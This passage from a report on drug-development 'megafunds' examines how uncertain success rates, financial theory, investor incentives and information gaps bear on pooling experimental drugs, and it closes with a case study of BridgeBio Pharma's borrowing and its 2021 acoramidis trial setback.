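The estimated success rate also depends on what counts as a project. If a company tests one drug against five cancers and wins approval for one, that is one success in five if each drug-disease pair is a project, or one in one if the drug is the project. Counting only each drug's lead disease raises Wong and colleagues' rate for cancer from 3.4% to 11.4%. A fund can use the higher rate only if its cost estimate covers everything the company spends on the drug, including trials in other diseases.

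Studies of large companies also tend to give higher rates. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, divided first approvals by the number of drugs in trials at 18 companies from 2006 to 2022. Their average of 14.3% weights every company equally. Pooling the companies gives 274 approvals from 2,092 drugs, or 13.1%.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) compiles 60 estimates of drug failure rates from 25 publications, covering 1963 to 2017. The implied success rates range from 1.8% to 31.2%. Even two studies of large companies over similar years differed, with one finding 11% and the other 19%. Several of the researchers belong to groups that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so their views on why drugs fail call for caution, but this matters less for failure rates they collected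 from other people's work.

These differences are large enough to reverse an investment decision. Kumar and colleagues' rare-disease example assumed a 25% chance of success, close to the 25.3% in an earlier industry study. Wong and colleagues found a success rate of 6.2% for rare diseases, or 13.6% excluding cancer. At 13.6%, the example's expected annual return would fall from 19.8% to 9.9%, and at 6.2% it would fall to -1.8%. Lo co-wrote both the Kumar and Wong papers.

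### Costs and payoffs are forecasts too

For the oldest projects in their simulations, Conter and Ion took trial costs from a 2003 study by DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski. The averages were $15.2 million for phase 1, $23.5 million for phase 2 and $86.3 million for phase 3, in 2000 dollars. The standard deviations were nearly as large, at $12.8 million, $22.1 million and $60.6 million.

Errors in the success rates also cause errors in the cost estimates, because a drug that fails early never reaches the expensive trials. With those averages and Conter and Ion's success rates for each phase, a drug that enters phase 1 costs about $60 million to test, or $290 million per approval. With Norstella's lower rates, the cost per drug falls to $38 million, but the cost per approval rises to $565 million.

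Much larger figures include more kinds of spending. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion of research spending per new drug, which covers a company's whole research budget, not only its trials. In the 2012 example, each drug costs $200 million and one in 20 succeeds, so the cost per success is $4 billion. A fund that buys drugs after the laboratory work should exclude the cost of that work but include the purchase price.

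To estimate the payoff, analysts forecast how many patients will take the drug, at what price and for how many years, then discount the profits. They often start from the sales of approved drugs, but approval doesn't guarantee a market. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* found that only 49% of 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011 appeared on a list of the top 3,000 drugs within ten years.

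The 2012 example assumes that a successful drug makes a profit of $2 billion a year. The drugs in Tendler and colleagues' data had average peak sales of $1.13 billion. If that were the annual profit, the 150-drug pool would return 5.7% a year instead of 11.9%. This comparison is rough. Counting only American sales makes the estimate too low, but treating peak sales as annual profit makes it too high, because sales are higher than profits and a drug doesn't stay at its peak for ten years.

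### Old averages and new projects

A success rate also reflects which drugs companies chose to continue. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* points out that the odds of success in late trials depend on how companies selected drugs in earlier ones.

Suppose that 20 of 100 drugs in phase 2 work, and that phase 3 identifies them perfectly. A strict company advances 30 drugs, including 18 that work, and has a 60% success rate in phase 3. A lenient company advances 60, including all 20 that work, and has a 33% success rate. If the lenient company used the strict company's 60% rate to forecast its own results, it would expect 36 approvals from a group in which only 20 drugs work. A megafund that planned to drop weak drugs sooner than other companies would likewise have different odds from theirs at every later stage.

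New kinds of treatment have short records, so forecasters use the records of older ones. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* used success rates from completed trials worldwide to estimate that a therapy in phase 1 had a 10.8% chance of reaching the market. Those rates may be the best available starting point, but a treatment that alters a patient's genes can fail for reasons that don't apply to pills.

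Early trial results can leave the odds of success uncertain, as they do for drugs developed with artificial intelligence. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells health data, reports that 75% of such programmes at small companies passed phase 1 in the latest three years. Using 75% instead of 47% in Norstella's calculation, with nothing else changed, would raise the overall chance of success from 6.7% to 10.6%. But phase 2 results were about the same as for similar companies' other drugs, and too few programmes had reached phase 3 to judge. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a high pass rate there is weak evidence that the drugs work.

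### An error that every project shares

Pooling projects partly cancels a forecaster's errors if the forecaster is too optimistic about some projects and too pessimistic about others, but not if the forecaster has the wrong success rate for all of them.

Suppose a fund thinks each of its drugs has a 5% chance of success, but the true rate for all of them is equally likely to be 3% or 7%. Suppose also that, given the true rate, the drugs succeed or fail independently. The chance that any two both succeed is the average of 0.03² and 0.07², or 0.29%, compared with 0.25% if the rate were certainly 5%. The drugs therefore behave as if they were correlated, even though they are biologically unrelated.

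In general, let p be the average success rate and τ the standard deviation of the possible true rates. The chance that two projects both succeed is p² + τ², so the covariance of their outcomes is τ² and the outcome correlation is:

τ² / (p(1 − p))

Here τ is two percentage points, and the correlation is 0.0004/0.0475, or about 0.008. This small correlation applies to every pair of drugs, so it raises the 150-drug pool's annualised volatility by half, from 34.6% to 52%, and its chance of losing money from 1.8% to about 8.5%. The pool is then only as diversified as 67 independent drugs, and no pool with this uncertainty, however large, could be as diversified as 120.

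Adding drugs would make the return more predictable only if the true success rate were known. A fund with 15,000 drugs would earn very close to 6.3% a year if the success rate were 3%, or 15.7% if it were 7%. It would almost certainly avoid a loss but would still have a 50% chance of missing a 10% target.

An uncertainty of two percentage points is plausible. Four estimates of the phase 1 success rate for cancer average about 5%, with a standard deviation of about two points: 3.4% from Wong and colleagues, 8.4% from Conter and Ion, 4.7% from Citeline, and 3.3% from *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology*. Some of that spread comes from different definitions, so it is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

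Success rates also change while a fund waits for results. Wong and colleagues, using the phase-by-phase method, found that the overall rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013. Rates in different areas of medicine tended to move together, which they took as a sign of a common cause. A fund that had spread its money across many diseases in 2005 would still have suffered from the decline. Trial results can also improve quickly. Citeline reports that the average success rate among diseases with at least 25 positive trials rose from 31% in 2024 to 42% in 2025, although choosing diseases by their number of positive trials favours the more successful ones.

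Forecasts of payoffs can share an error in the same way. If a change in drug pricing could make all the drugs sell for 30% more or 30% less than expected, the volatility of the 150-drug pool rises from 36% to 48% of its expected payoff. Buying more drugs can't bring it below 30%.

A fund can limit its losses from a wrong estimate by spending in stages. If the first 50 drugs produced no successes, the chance that the true success rate was 3% rather than 7% would rise from 50% to 89%, and the fund could stop buying. Final results would take ten years, so in practice the fund would have to judge from early trials.

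### Can experts do better?

Experts can use details that an average leaves out, such as how strong the laboratory evidence is, but they may also be too hopeful. When researchers plan a trial, they assume how well the treatment will work and usually make the trial large enough to have an 80–90% chance of a positive result if they are right. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* compared the plans and results of 50 trials, and only 25 had a positive result. These included 10 of the 15 industry trials and 15 of the 35 trials led by independent investigators. The shortfall from 80–90% suggests optimism, although some planners assume the smallest effect worth finding rather than the one they expect. Another 31 trials had no suitable report of their main results, and those may have gone worse.

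Reviewers of grant applications have some ability to pick better projects. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, though neither measures profit directly. But reviewers often disagree. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, and two scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than scores for different ones. Both studies included only projects that eventually won funding, so reviewers may be better at rejecting bad applications than at ranking good ones.

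Large drug companies employ many experts to choose their projects, yet their records don't show that some choose much better than others. Schuhmacher and colleagues report success rates from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. The Amgen figure looks like a mistake, because their table lists 13 approvals from 95 drugs, or 13.7%. The remaining differences among the 18 companies are no larger than luck would produce if every drug had the same 13.1% chance of approval. Approval rates are also a poor measure of commercial judgment. AbbVie had the lowest rate, but its arthritis drug, Humira, had total sales of nearly $200 billion.

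Better selection would be very valuable if it were possible. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, half of a typical fund's 150 projects are duds. Replacing them all with sound projects would double the fund's average success rate to 10% and raise its owners' return from 17.2% to 27.1% a year. Yang and colleagues also assume that a fund could catch 95% of duds by spending 30% of its money on laboratory and computer checks. The 95% comes from a formula they chose, not from a test of such checks.

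### Fields with almost no record

Drug records limit the range of plausible forecasts. If 5% of the 733 cancer drugs in the 2012 simulations had succeeded, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.8 percentage points. Investors could dispute the 5% because trials are missing or standards have changed, but they couldn't use those records to defend a 50% chance of success.

Fusion has no track record that could limit the error in its estimated odds. Even 20 failures in a row would be consistent with a 14% chance of success for each company, since 20 independent companies with those odds would all fail about 5% of the time. Physicists can calculate how much energy a reactor should produce, but the cost of its electricity in 15 years and the price of power from rival sources are much harder to forecast. If a company that needs $1.4 billion has a 5% chance of success instead of 10%, the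 value it must reach for investors to earn 10% a year doubles from about $57 billion to $115 billion.

Uncertainty about the odds makes a fusion pool less diversified, as does the shared risk that fusion can't compete on price. If every design had the same chance of success, and that chance was equally likely to be 0% or 20%, twenty designs would spread risk only about as well as six independent ones.

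## Why pool projects in one fund when investors can diversify for themselves?

So far, this report has compared a pool with putting everything into one drug, but few real investors face that choice. A pension plan owns thousands of investments, so the failure of one small drug company barely affects it. It isn't obvious what such a plan gains from a fund that diversifies on its behalf.

### The objection from financial theory

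The *capital asset pricing model*, which the economists William Sharpe, John Lintner and Fischer Black developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, gives the return that a well-diversified investor should require:

required return = risk-free return + β × (expected market return − risk-free return)

Beta (β) measures an investment's systematic risk. It equals the correlation between the investment's returns and the market's, times the ratio of the investment's volatility to the market's. An investment with a beta of 1 tends to rise and fall as much as the market.

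A drug can be extremely volatile and still have a beta of 0 if neither its trial results nor its sale price is correlated with the economy. If the risk-free return is 4%, investors should require only a 4% return on that drug. The drug in the 2012 example has an expected return of 11.9%, so it would be a bargain even without pooling. Pooling wouldn't lower the required return, because a pool's beta is the average of its projects' betas. This is a serious problem for megafunds, since pooling can make more projects worth funding only if it lowers the return that investors require.

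Borrowing doesn't help either, according to a theorem that Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published in 1958. In a market without taxes, bankruptcy costs or other frictions, dividing a company's income between lenders and owners leaves its total value unchanged. Suppose a pool has a beta of 1 and an expected return of 10%, the same as the market. If it borrows half its capital at 4%, its owners can expect a 16% return. But their beta doubles to 2, so the return they require also rises to 16%.

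The same reasoning applies to pooling. At a discount rate of 10%, each drug in the 2012 example has a present value of about $237 million, so 150 of them are worth $35.5 billion. If a pool of 150 sold for $40 billion, rivals could buy similar drugs one at a time, assemble their own pools and undercut it until the price fell to $35.5 billion.

Investors can also do the pooling themselves. NYU Stern's *Total Betas by Sector* (2026) covers 496 American biotechnology companies, with an average beta of 1.14 and an average correlation with the market of about 21%. If the market's volatility is 16%, a typical company's is about 88%. An investor who bought shares in 150 such companies would have a volatility of about 20%, assuming that the companies share no risks beyond the market's. (They do share some, such as changes in drug-pricing policy, so the true figure would be higher.)

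On this view, a drug that costs $200 million and is worth $237 million should attract funding without a megafund. The theory may be wrong in detail. Fama and French (2004), in *Capital Asset Pricing Model*, discuss its empirical problems, which may come from its simplifying assumptions or from the difficulty of testing it. But a better formula wouldn't necessarily justify a megafund. Investors could still remove most company-specific risk with a cheap portfolio of shares, so the case for a pool has to rest on something they can't do for themselves.

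### How much market risk do biotechnology companies carry?

Lo and Thakor (2021), in *Financing Biomedical Innovation*, agree that scientific risk is specific to each project, but they argue that small drug companies still carry a lot of systematic risk because they have to keep raising money. Raising money is easy when share prices rise and hard when they fall, so the state of the market helps determine which companies can finish their trials.

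They list the betas of eight large drug companies and eight biotechnology companies in August 2020. The large companies' betas ranged from 0.22 (Eli Lilly) to 0.73 (Pfizer). Seven of the biotechnology companies had betas between 1.14 and 2.03. The eighth, Moderna, had a beta of 0.10, but its share price had soared during the pandemic and it had already raised a lot of money.

The next table applies these betas to the drug in the 2012 example, using Lo and Thakor's assumptions of a 4% risk-free return and a 10% expected market return.

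| | Average beta | Required annual return | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug with no link to the market | 0 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Eight large drug companies, 2020 | 0.51 | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| 496 biotechnology companies, 2026 | 1.14 | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Eight biotechnology companies, 2020 | 1.43 | 12.6% | 5.3% |

With a 5% chance of success, the drug is worth funding at every beta except the last. If a pool could bring the required return down from 12.6% to 7.1%, many more projects would be worth funding.

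A fund of experimental drugs probably couldn't achieve a beta as low as those of large drug companies, which are low partly because the companies earn steady income from approved drugs. The gap between pharmaceutical and biotechnology betas also depends on which companies are included. Across 228 pharmaceutical companies, not just the largest, NYU Stern reports an average beta of 0.98, not far below the 1.14 for biotechnology. Raising money in advance would remove some of a pool's financing risk, but the market would still affect the prices of its successful drugs.

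### Private projects and undiversified middlemen

An investor can't buy shares in a project that belongs to a university or a private company. Fernandez and colleagues use this point to distinguish a megafund from a mutual fund, which is limited to listed companies. A megafund could also buy patents, royalties and stakes in startups, and its managers would take part in scientific decisions instead of only picking shares.

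This reply is stronger for fusion, where most companies are private, than for drug development. American drug companies can list their shares when their only projects are still in the laboratory, as Lo and Thakor point out, so ordinary shareholders can invest in quite early research. Large institutions can also invest in private companies through many venture funds.

Venture capitalists themselves find it harder to diversify. Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity*, start from the fact that a venture capitalist can oversee only a few companies and has much of their wealth tied to how those companies do. Investors insist on that tie because the venture capitalist would otherwise have little reason to work hard. So the venture capitalist, who negotiates with the entrepreneur, cares about risks that the fund's investors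 have diversified away.

The entrepreneur then has to give up several times what the venture capitalist wants for bearing those risks. Suppose a venture capitalist keeps a fifth of any profit and wants an extra $1 million to take on an unusually risky project. The entrepreneur has to give up $5 million of expected profit, because the outside investors receive the other $4 million. Some projects that are worth funding at the market's required return can't meet these terms.

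Ewens and colleagues tested the theory on American venture capital and buyout funds. They measured each fund's *alpha*, its after-fee return above the level expected from its beta. Alpha was 2.55% per quarter (about 10.6% a year) for the 25% of venture funds with the most fund-specific risk, and −1.6% per quarter (about −6.2% a year) for the 25% with the least.

Luck could produce part of this pattern, because venture payoffs are very uneven. Even if all funds had identical prospects, one that happened to own a huge winner would have both a high return and a volatile record. The pattern held after checks for when each fund started and at what stage it invested, but those checks wouldn't remove the effect of luck.

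If the theory is right, diversification could greatly reduce the return investors require. NYU Stern calculates a "total beta" for owners who have all their money in one company, by dividing the ordinary beta by the correlation with the market. For biotechnology it is 5.49, which implies a required return of about 37% a year. To provide that return, the drug in the 2012 example would need a 38% chance of success, compared with 4.6% for a diversified investor. Venture capitalists hold more than one company, so they fall somewhere in between.

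### What outsiders cannot judge

Modigliani and Miller's theorem assumes that buyers and sellers know the same things, but drug developers usually know far more about their projects than investors do. Lo and Thakor explain that low odds of success make this gap worse, because even after a failure an outsider can't easily tell a bad project from a good one that was unlucky. Investors who fear bad projects offer less for every project, and the owners of good ones may then refuse to sell.

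Pooling can help because a seller's private knowledge matters less when it concerns many independent projects. Suppose a fund owns 100 drugs. Each is equally likely to be worth $50 million or $150 million, and only the fund knows which are which. It needs cash, so it would sell any drug for as little as 80% of its value. If buyers offered the average value of $100 million per drug, the fund would sell only the $50 million drugs, since it wants at least $120 million for the others. So buyers would offer $50 million, and the better drugs would go unsold. But the 100 drugs together are worth close to $10 billion, so competing buyers could safely pay about that for the whole pool.

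Glode, Opp and Sverchkov (2022) show in *To pool or not to pool?* that the advantage of pooling can reverse when a buyer has market power. Suppose a fund has 100 drugs, each worth either $90 million or $110 million, and would accept 80% of a drug's value from the only buyer. If the fund sells the drugs separately, the buyer's best offer is $88 million each, the least the fund would accept for a $110 million drug, so the fund gets $8.8 billion in total. If the fund sells them as a pool, the buyer knows the total value is very close to $10 billion and can offer just $8 billion. A megafund that sold its drugs in bulk to one of a few large companies could face this problem.

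Outsiders also have trouble judging the experiments. In the model in *Moral Hazard in Experiment Design* (Bolton, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an investor can see whether a venture passed an early test but not how demanding the test was. Founders enjoy working on their ventures and don't pay for later development, so they prefer tests that are easy to pass. The investor expects this and may refuse to pay even for the first test.

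For example, suppose that 10% of drugs work, a working drug is worth $600 million, development costs $100 million and an early test costs $5 million. With a perfect test, the investor develops only the drugs that work and makes an average of $45 million per drug tested. If the founder chooses a test that also passes 60% of the useless drugs, the investor would lose an average of $9 million per drug tested, so a project that ought to be very profitable doesn't get funded.

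Giving the founder more shares doesn't usually solve this, because shares make the project's survival even more valuable to the founder. Bolton and colleagues find that paying founders for proof of failure can work, but the amount has to be about right. If it is too high, founders will design tests that fail good projects. They also suggest that an outside organisation could check the design of experiments. A pool could employ scientists to do this and offer researchers a place on another project when theirs failed. Specialist venture funds can do some of this too, so the advantage comes from expertise as much as from size.

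### Investors who want bonds

The theorem also assumes that any investor can buy any asset. But many institutions restrict what they may own, and some may buy only bonds with a good credit rating. A pool can sell them senior tranches, while a company with one drug has nothing comparable to offer.

The bond market is much larger than venture capital, but its size doesn't show how much investors would value an extra bond. Two of the large investors that Fernandez and colleagues mention, California's public employee pension plan and Norway's government pension fund, own shares as well as bonds, so they could already invest in small drug companies. Investors who want bonds can also lend to large drug companies such as Roche, which issued $16.5 billion of bonds in 2009 to help pay for its purchase of Genentech.

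The gain from reaching bond buyers is probably modest. Suppose they accept a return one percentage point below a fair return for the risk. The 150-drug pool borrows 56% of its capital, so its overall cost of capital would fall from 10% to about 9.4%, and the break-even chance of success would fall from 4.2% to 4.0%. Even that gain would be illusory if buyers accepted the lower return only because they underestimated the correlation between drugs.

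Fernandez and colleagues also suggest that companies selling annuities might want these bonds as a hedge, because annuities cost them more when people live longer. But a bond never pays more than the promised amount, however well the drugs work, so equity in the pool would be a better hedge.

### Trials that run out of money

A diversified shareholder still loses if a good trial stops because the company can't raise more money. Owning 150 companies gives little protection when a weak market affects all of them at once. A pool that raises money in advance could keep its trials going.

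The most direct evidence comes from Conter and Ion, who found that the share of terminated American trials that ended for lack of money rose from 2.2% in 2000 to 7.8% in 2023. These terminations were more common when investors were pessimistic and the stock market was volatile, even after Conter and Ion allowed for the upward trend, trial length and whether one of the 20 largest drug companies sponsored the trial. The link with a shortage of new share listings is less certain because it rests on only 24 yearly totals.

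Part of the rise may reflect a change in who runs trials. The 20 largest companies sponsored 28% of trials worldwide in 2003 and 11% in 2023, and their trials seldom end for lack of money. Investors may also withdraw because a drug looks weak, in which case "lack of funding" partly reflects a scientific judgment. The link with market conditions suggests that weak drugs aren't the whole explanation, since the state of the stock market isn't evidence about whether a particular drug works.

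But few trials end for lack of money. The full worldwide database has 1,268, about 0.3% of the total. In the United States, about 17% of all trials end early, so the 7.8% for 2023 is roughly one trial in 75. If a pool prevented every such termination, a drug that had to complete three trials would be about 4% more likely to succeed. That would raise the 2012 drug's chance from 5% to 5.2%, and the pool's expected return from 11.9% to 12.3%.

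The true effect could be larger, because the database doesn't include trials that never began. Some companies that run short of money may also give another reason for ending a trial. More than 8,300 trials ended because of business decisions such as a change in priorities. Conter and Ion doubt that lack of money explains most of these, because such endings are more common at the largest companies.

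Research that Lo and Thakor review also points to a larger effect, in which a lack of money limits drug development. One study found that even brief stock market declines led companies to abandon drugs in early development. Another found that companies that gained from Medicare Part D, which extended American public insurance to prescription drugs, went on to develop more novel drugs. This suggests that a lack of money had been holding them back. A pool could ease that shortage, but so could any investor willing to commit more money to each company in advance.

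### Choosing and stopping projects

An investor who owns shares in 150 companies can't tell them which projects to choose, and many may choose the same approach. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) argues that a company with a single project will pick the most promising approach, while a company with several will try different approaches in case that one fails. Nearly 40% of the Alzheimer's projects that companies started between 1998 and 2008 relied on the amyloid hypothesis.

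They tested the idea on 49,866 early drug projects in 241 classes of treatment. In classes where companies averaged one more project each, the variety of biological targets was more than three standard deviations higher. Classes with more variety were more likely to have at least one project reach human trials, but had a lower success rate per project.

So a pool might own a more varied set of drugs than 150 separate companies would, but it might also have fewer successes. That tradeoff is good for a patient who needs one working drug, but it gives an investor who earns money on every success a lower expected return in exchange for less risk. Companies with only one project were also more likely to try entirely new targets, so replacing them all with a few large funds could leave some ideas untested.

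A pooled fund may also be better at dropping weak projects. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) compared 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all owned by listed companies. Companies that had not yet developed a drug successfully were more likely to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2. But their phase 2 results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach phase 3 or win approval.

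Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to abandon it, even when doing so would benefit shareholders. Another possibility is that companies without an approved drug have worse judgment, or need a phase 2 trial to attract a buyer. But the pattern was stronger among inexperienced companies with a lot of cash, which fits the idea that managers continue because they have the money to. Giving small companies more money, the obvious remedy for trials that run out of it, could therefore prolong bad projects.

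Better decisions about which projects to stop could be worth more to a pool than selling bonds. If the 150-drug pool saved a tenth of its costs by dropping failures early, without losing any successes, its expected return would rise from 11.9% to 13.1% a year. If it also dropped a tenth of the drugs that would have succeeded, the gain would disappear.

A pool may also stop projects for reasons unrelated to science, such as competition between two of its own drugs. Suppose two drugs for the same disease would each earn $1 billion alone, or $600 million each if both reached the market. Finishing the second drug costs $300 million. A separate company would finish it and make a $300 million profit, but a fund that owned both would not, because the second drug would add only $200 million to the fund's income. Patients would lose a choice of treatment and perhaps a lower price. Lo and Thakor cite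 evidence that venture capitalists with stakes in competing companies shut down some projects for this reason.

### The costs of size

A fund that buys many drugs quickly may get the ones their owners most want to sell. Suppose drugs in phase 1 are worth anything from $10 million to $50 million, with every value equally likely, and only their owners know which are which. If the fund offers the average value, $30 million, for each drug, owners of drugs worth more will refuse, and the drugs it buys will be worth $20 million on average.

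The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) cites two studies which found that drugs companies licensed from others were less successful than drugs they developed themselves, and another which found that licensing improved the odds. A careful buyer can examine each drug before paying, but a fund under pressure to spend has less time to do so. Lo and Thakor describe research which found that when companies rushed to buy replacements after a phase 3 failure, the purchases did poorly. Fernandez and colleagues themselves expect spending a megafund's money well to be harder than raising it, especially if the money arrives quickly.

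A large fund also weakens its managers' incentives. Ewens and colleagues consider diversifying venture capitalists' risk by merging many investments into one fund and paying everyone according to the total result. They reject the idea because it would break the link between a manager's pay and the manager's own projects. Suppose extra work by one manager would add $5 million to a project's expected profit. A manager who receives a fifth of that project's profit gains $1 million. If 30 managers instead share a fifth of the whole fund's profit equally, the same work earns the manager about $33,000. The fund can pay managers for their own projects, but then they bear the project-specific risks that pooling was supposed to remove.

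Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that large portfolios of very different projects are hard to manage. They note that Royalty Pharma managed $8 billion with 19 professionals and a network of outside consultants. But Royalty Pharma mostly bought rights to income from drugs that other companies had already developed, so its example is weak evidence about running 150 experimental projects.

Past venture returns are a further warning about large funds. Fernandez and colleagues cite a book by Lerner, Leamon and Hardymon in which returns declined in funds above $500 million. Size may not be the only cause. Managers often raise their largest funds after a lucky run or during a boom, when startups are expensive, and returns would then disappoint whatever the fund's size. A $30 billion megafund would be 60 times that threshold, so nobody can predict its performance from these data.

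Fernandez and colleagues reply that a megafund can offer lower returns because it is less risky. But in the capital asset pricing model, investors accept a lower return only for less systematic risk. A pension plan that is already diversified has no reason to accept less from a megafund merely because the fund has spread its scientific risk. The reply applies only to investors who would otherwise own just a few long shots, or to a pool that lowers systematic risk by securing its funding in advance.

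### Are there enough good projects?

Fernandez and colleagues believe that biomedical research has more ideas and trained people than it has money to fund. They base this on published research and informal conversations with people in universities and industry. The data Arora and colleagues used include about 1,800 early projects a year. A fund that needed 150 would have to buy about one in twelve of a year's projects, and ten such funds would need most of them.

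The quality of each added project matters more than the number of projects. Suppose the 150-drug fund adds 50 more drugs that cost the same but have only a 3.5% chance of success. The average chance across all 200 drugs is about 4.6%, still above the 4.2% needed to earn 10% a year, and the fund's expected return falls only from 11.9% to 11.0%. But each new drug costs $200 million and is worth about $166 million, so the expansion loses $1.7 billion of value. Managers in the 2012 simulations received 0.5% of the fund's assets each year, and at that rate the additional $10 billion of projects would raise their fees by $50 million a year.

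## What have real companies and funds built on this idea achieved?

Nobody has raised a $30 billion megafund, but several companies have pooled experimental drugs on a smaller scale. BridgeBio Pharma is the closest to the original proposal. Lo, his former student Neil Kumar and others founded it in 2015 to develop drugs for genetic diseases, and Kumar became its chief executive.

Kumar and colleagues, all of whom were founders or executives of BridgeBio, wrote the main published account of the company. They are frank about several setbacks but call the company a proof of concept for portfolio theory. Company filings and outside reporting support most of their facts, but give less support to the idea that diversification made the company a success.

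### Why a fund became a company

Kumar and Brian Stephenson, later the chief financial officer, first planned a $1 billion fund. Investors were more interested in the individual drugs than in the fund that would own them. Many asked why Kumar didn't pick the best drug and build a company around it. Doing so would have removed the diversification that was the point of the plan.

Investors had various objections to BridgeBio. Large institutions preferred established drug companies, and the firms that manage rich families' money thought early-stage drugs were too risky. Hedge funds could accept the risk, but many thought BridgeBio looked too much like a fund, and they didn't want to invest in other funds. Some investors also thought the team lacked a track record.

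Kumar's solution was to set up BridgeBio as a parent company with a separate subsidiary for each drug or disease. The parent, or "hub", handles finance, regulation and sales, while each subsidiary, or "spoke", has a small team that works on its own science. This structure needed much less money at the start. Kumar also stopped pitching the megafund theory to investors and talked about patients and promising drugs instead. By the end of 2015, the investment firms KKR and Perceptive had helped BridgeBio reach its first fundraising target of $40 million.

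A subsidiary could also raise its own money. In 2016 BridgeBio bought Eidos, a startup with a drug, acoramidis, for a fatal disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart. BridgeBio committed $27 million to it. In 2018 Eidos raised $64 million privately and $122 million by listing its shares, and BridgeBio kept about 65% of the company.

One disadvantage of a listed company is that it has to keep raising money, at whatever price investors will pay at the time. A fund like the one in the 2012 proposal raises its money once and reports its result at the end. BridgeBio listed its own shares in June 2019 at $17 each, and from then on its ability to pay for any one drug depended partly on how investors valued the others.

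### How BridgeBio borrowed

In March 2020 BridgeBio borrowed $550 million for seven years at 2.5% interest, and in January 2021 it borrowed nearly $750 million for eight years at 2.25%. These were *convertible notes*, bonds that lenders can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. According to Kumar and colleagues, investors used the simulation method from the 2012 paper to estimate how likely BridgeBio's trials were to produce enough value to repay the notes.

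Lenders accepted 2.5% interest partly because they would profit if BridgeBio's shares rose, so the low rates don't show that they thought the debt nearly risk-free. In November 2021, BridgeBio took an ordinary loan of $450 million from six lenders at 9% interest, which is a better guide to its borrowing costs.

That loan came with an option to borrow up to $300 million more, on terms that applied portfolio theory. BridgeBio could borrow the full amount if acoramidis succeeded in the first part of its phase 3 trial, or if any three of five other drug programmes had good early results. It could borrow $200 million if two of the five had good results, and $100 million if only one did.

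Suppose acoramidis failed and each of the other five drugs had an even chance of a good result. If their results were independent, BridgeBio could borrow an extra $228 million on average, with only a 3% chance of no extra borrowing. If all five succeeded or failed together, the average would be $150 million and the chance of no extra borrowing would be 50%. So the option was worth more to BridgeBio because its drugs treated unrelated diseases.

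Kumar and colleagues write that BridgeBio raised more than $2 billion of debt between March 2020 and November 2021, but the borrowings they list for those months total about $1.75 billion. The total passes $2 billion only if it includes the $300 million option, which BridgeBio could not have drawn until trial results came in. The option isn't among the debts they list for the end of 2023, so BridgeBio had apparently either left it undrawn or repaid it by then.

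### The test of December 2021

The acoramidis trial had two goals. The first, after 12 months, was to improve the distance patients could walk in six minutes. The second, after 30 months, was to reduce deaths and hospital stays for heart problems. On 27 December 2021 BridgeBio announced that the drug had missed the first goal. Its shares fell 67%, from $40.62 at the previous trading day's close to $13.43. They later fell as low as $5.21.

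BridgeBio's other drugs treated different diseases in different ways, so the result was no guide to whether they would work. Three of them went on to produce good early results. The theory held in the narrow sense that the outcomes were about as unrelated as anyone could have hoped.

But the failure hurt the other programmes by making money scarce for all of them. BridgeBio cut 30% of its staff in the following quarter. It paused programmes that were no longer worth their cost at the return investors now demanded, and found partners to pay for others. It also sold an FDA voucher for a faster drug review for $110 million. American biotechnology shares were falling at the same time, and XBI, an exchange-traded fund that holds them, lost about half its value between February 2021 and the end of 2022.

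BridgeBio's projects had no biology in common, but they became correlated through the company's finances because it still had to raise money. Simulations that treat trial results as independent leave this out.

### Thirty programmes, but mostly one drug

Counting projects is a good measure of diversification only if the projects are worth about the same. Let w be each project's share of the pool's total value. If the projects are independent and equally volatile for their size, the pool is as diversified as this number of equal projects:

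1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The next table applies the formula to a company with 30 programmes. One is worth more than the others, which share the remaining value equally.

| Largest programme's share of value | Equivalent number of equal programmes |
|---|---|
| 3.3% (all equal) | 30 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 67% | 2.2 |

BridgeBio has had more than 30 programmes since it began. The fall in its shares might suggest that one drug, acoramidis, made up two-thirds of its value in December 2021. If so, its diversification was closer to that of a two-drug company.

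The fall in the share price is only a rough measure of how much of the company's value came from acoramidis. Debt exaggerates the fall. If a company has assets of $100 and debts of $25, its shareholders lose 67% when the assets lose half their value. Investors may also have marked down every programme because money would be harder to raise. But acoramidis could still meet its second goal, so it hadn't lost all its value. It may therefore have made up more of the company's original value than the fall suggests.

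BridgeBio had also chosen to become more concentrated. In early 2021 it bought back the part of Eidos that it didn't own. Kumar and colleagues explain that they thought the market undervalued acoramidis, and they may well have been right, given how the drug has sold since. But the company had issued convertible notes on the strength of a diversified portfolio, then used some of the money to buy more of its largest holding less than a year before that holding's most important test. If outside shareholders had still owned a third of Eidos, they would have borne a third of the loss.

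### What kept the company alive

Kumar and colleagues say BridgeBio's survival shows the power of diversification. Money the company had borrowed before the failure paid for most of its work in 2022, and they believe that without it BridgeBio would have had to stop all but its most advanced programmes. Lenders had provided the money partly because BridgeBio had many drugs. The company also benefited from borrowing when interest rates were near their lowest in decades.

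When borrowing, Kumar and Stephenson usually cared more about having a long time to repay and few conditions than about a low interest rate. An interest coverage test like the one in the 2012 simulations could have forced BridgeBio to sell its best programmes in 2022, when buyers were offering very little.

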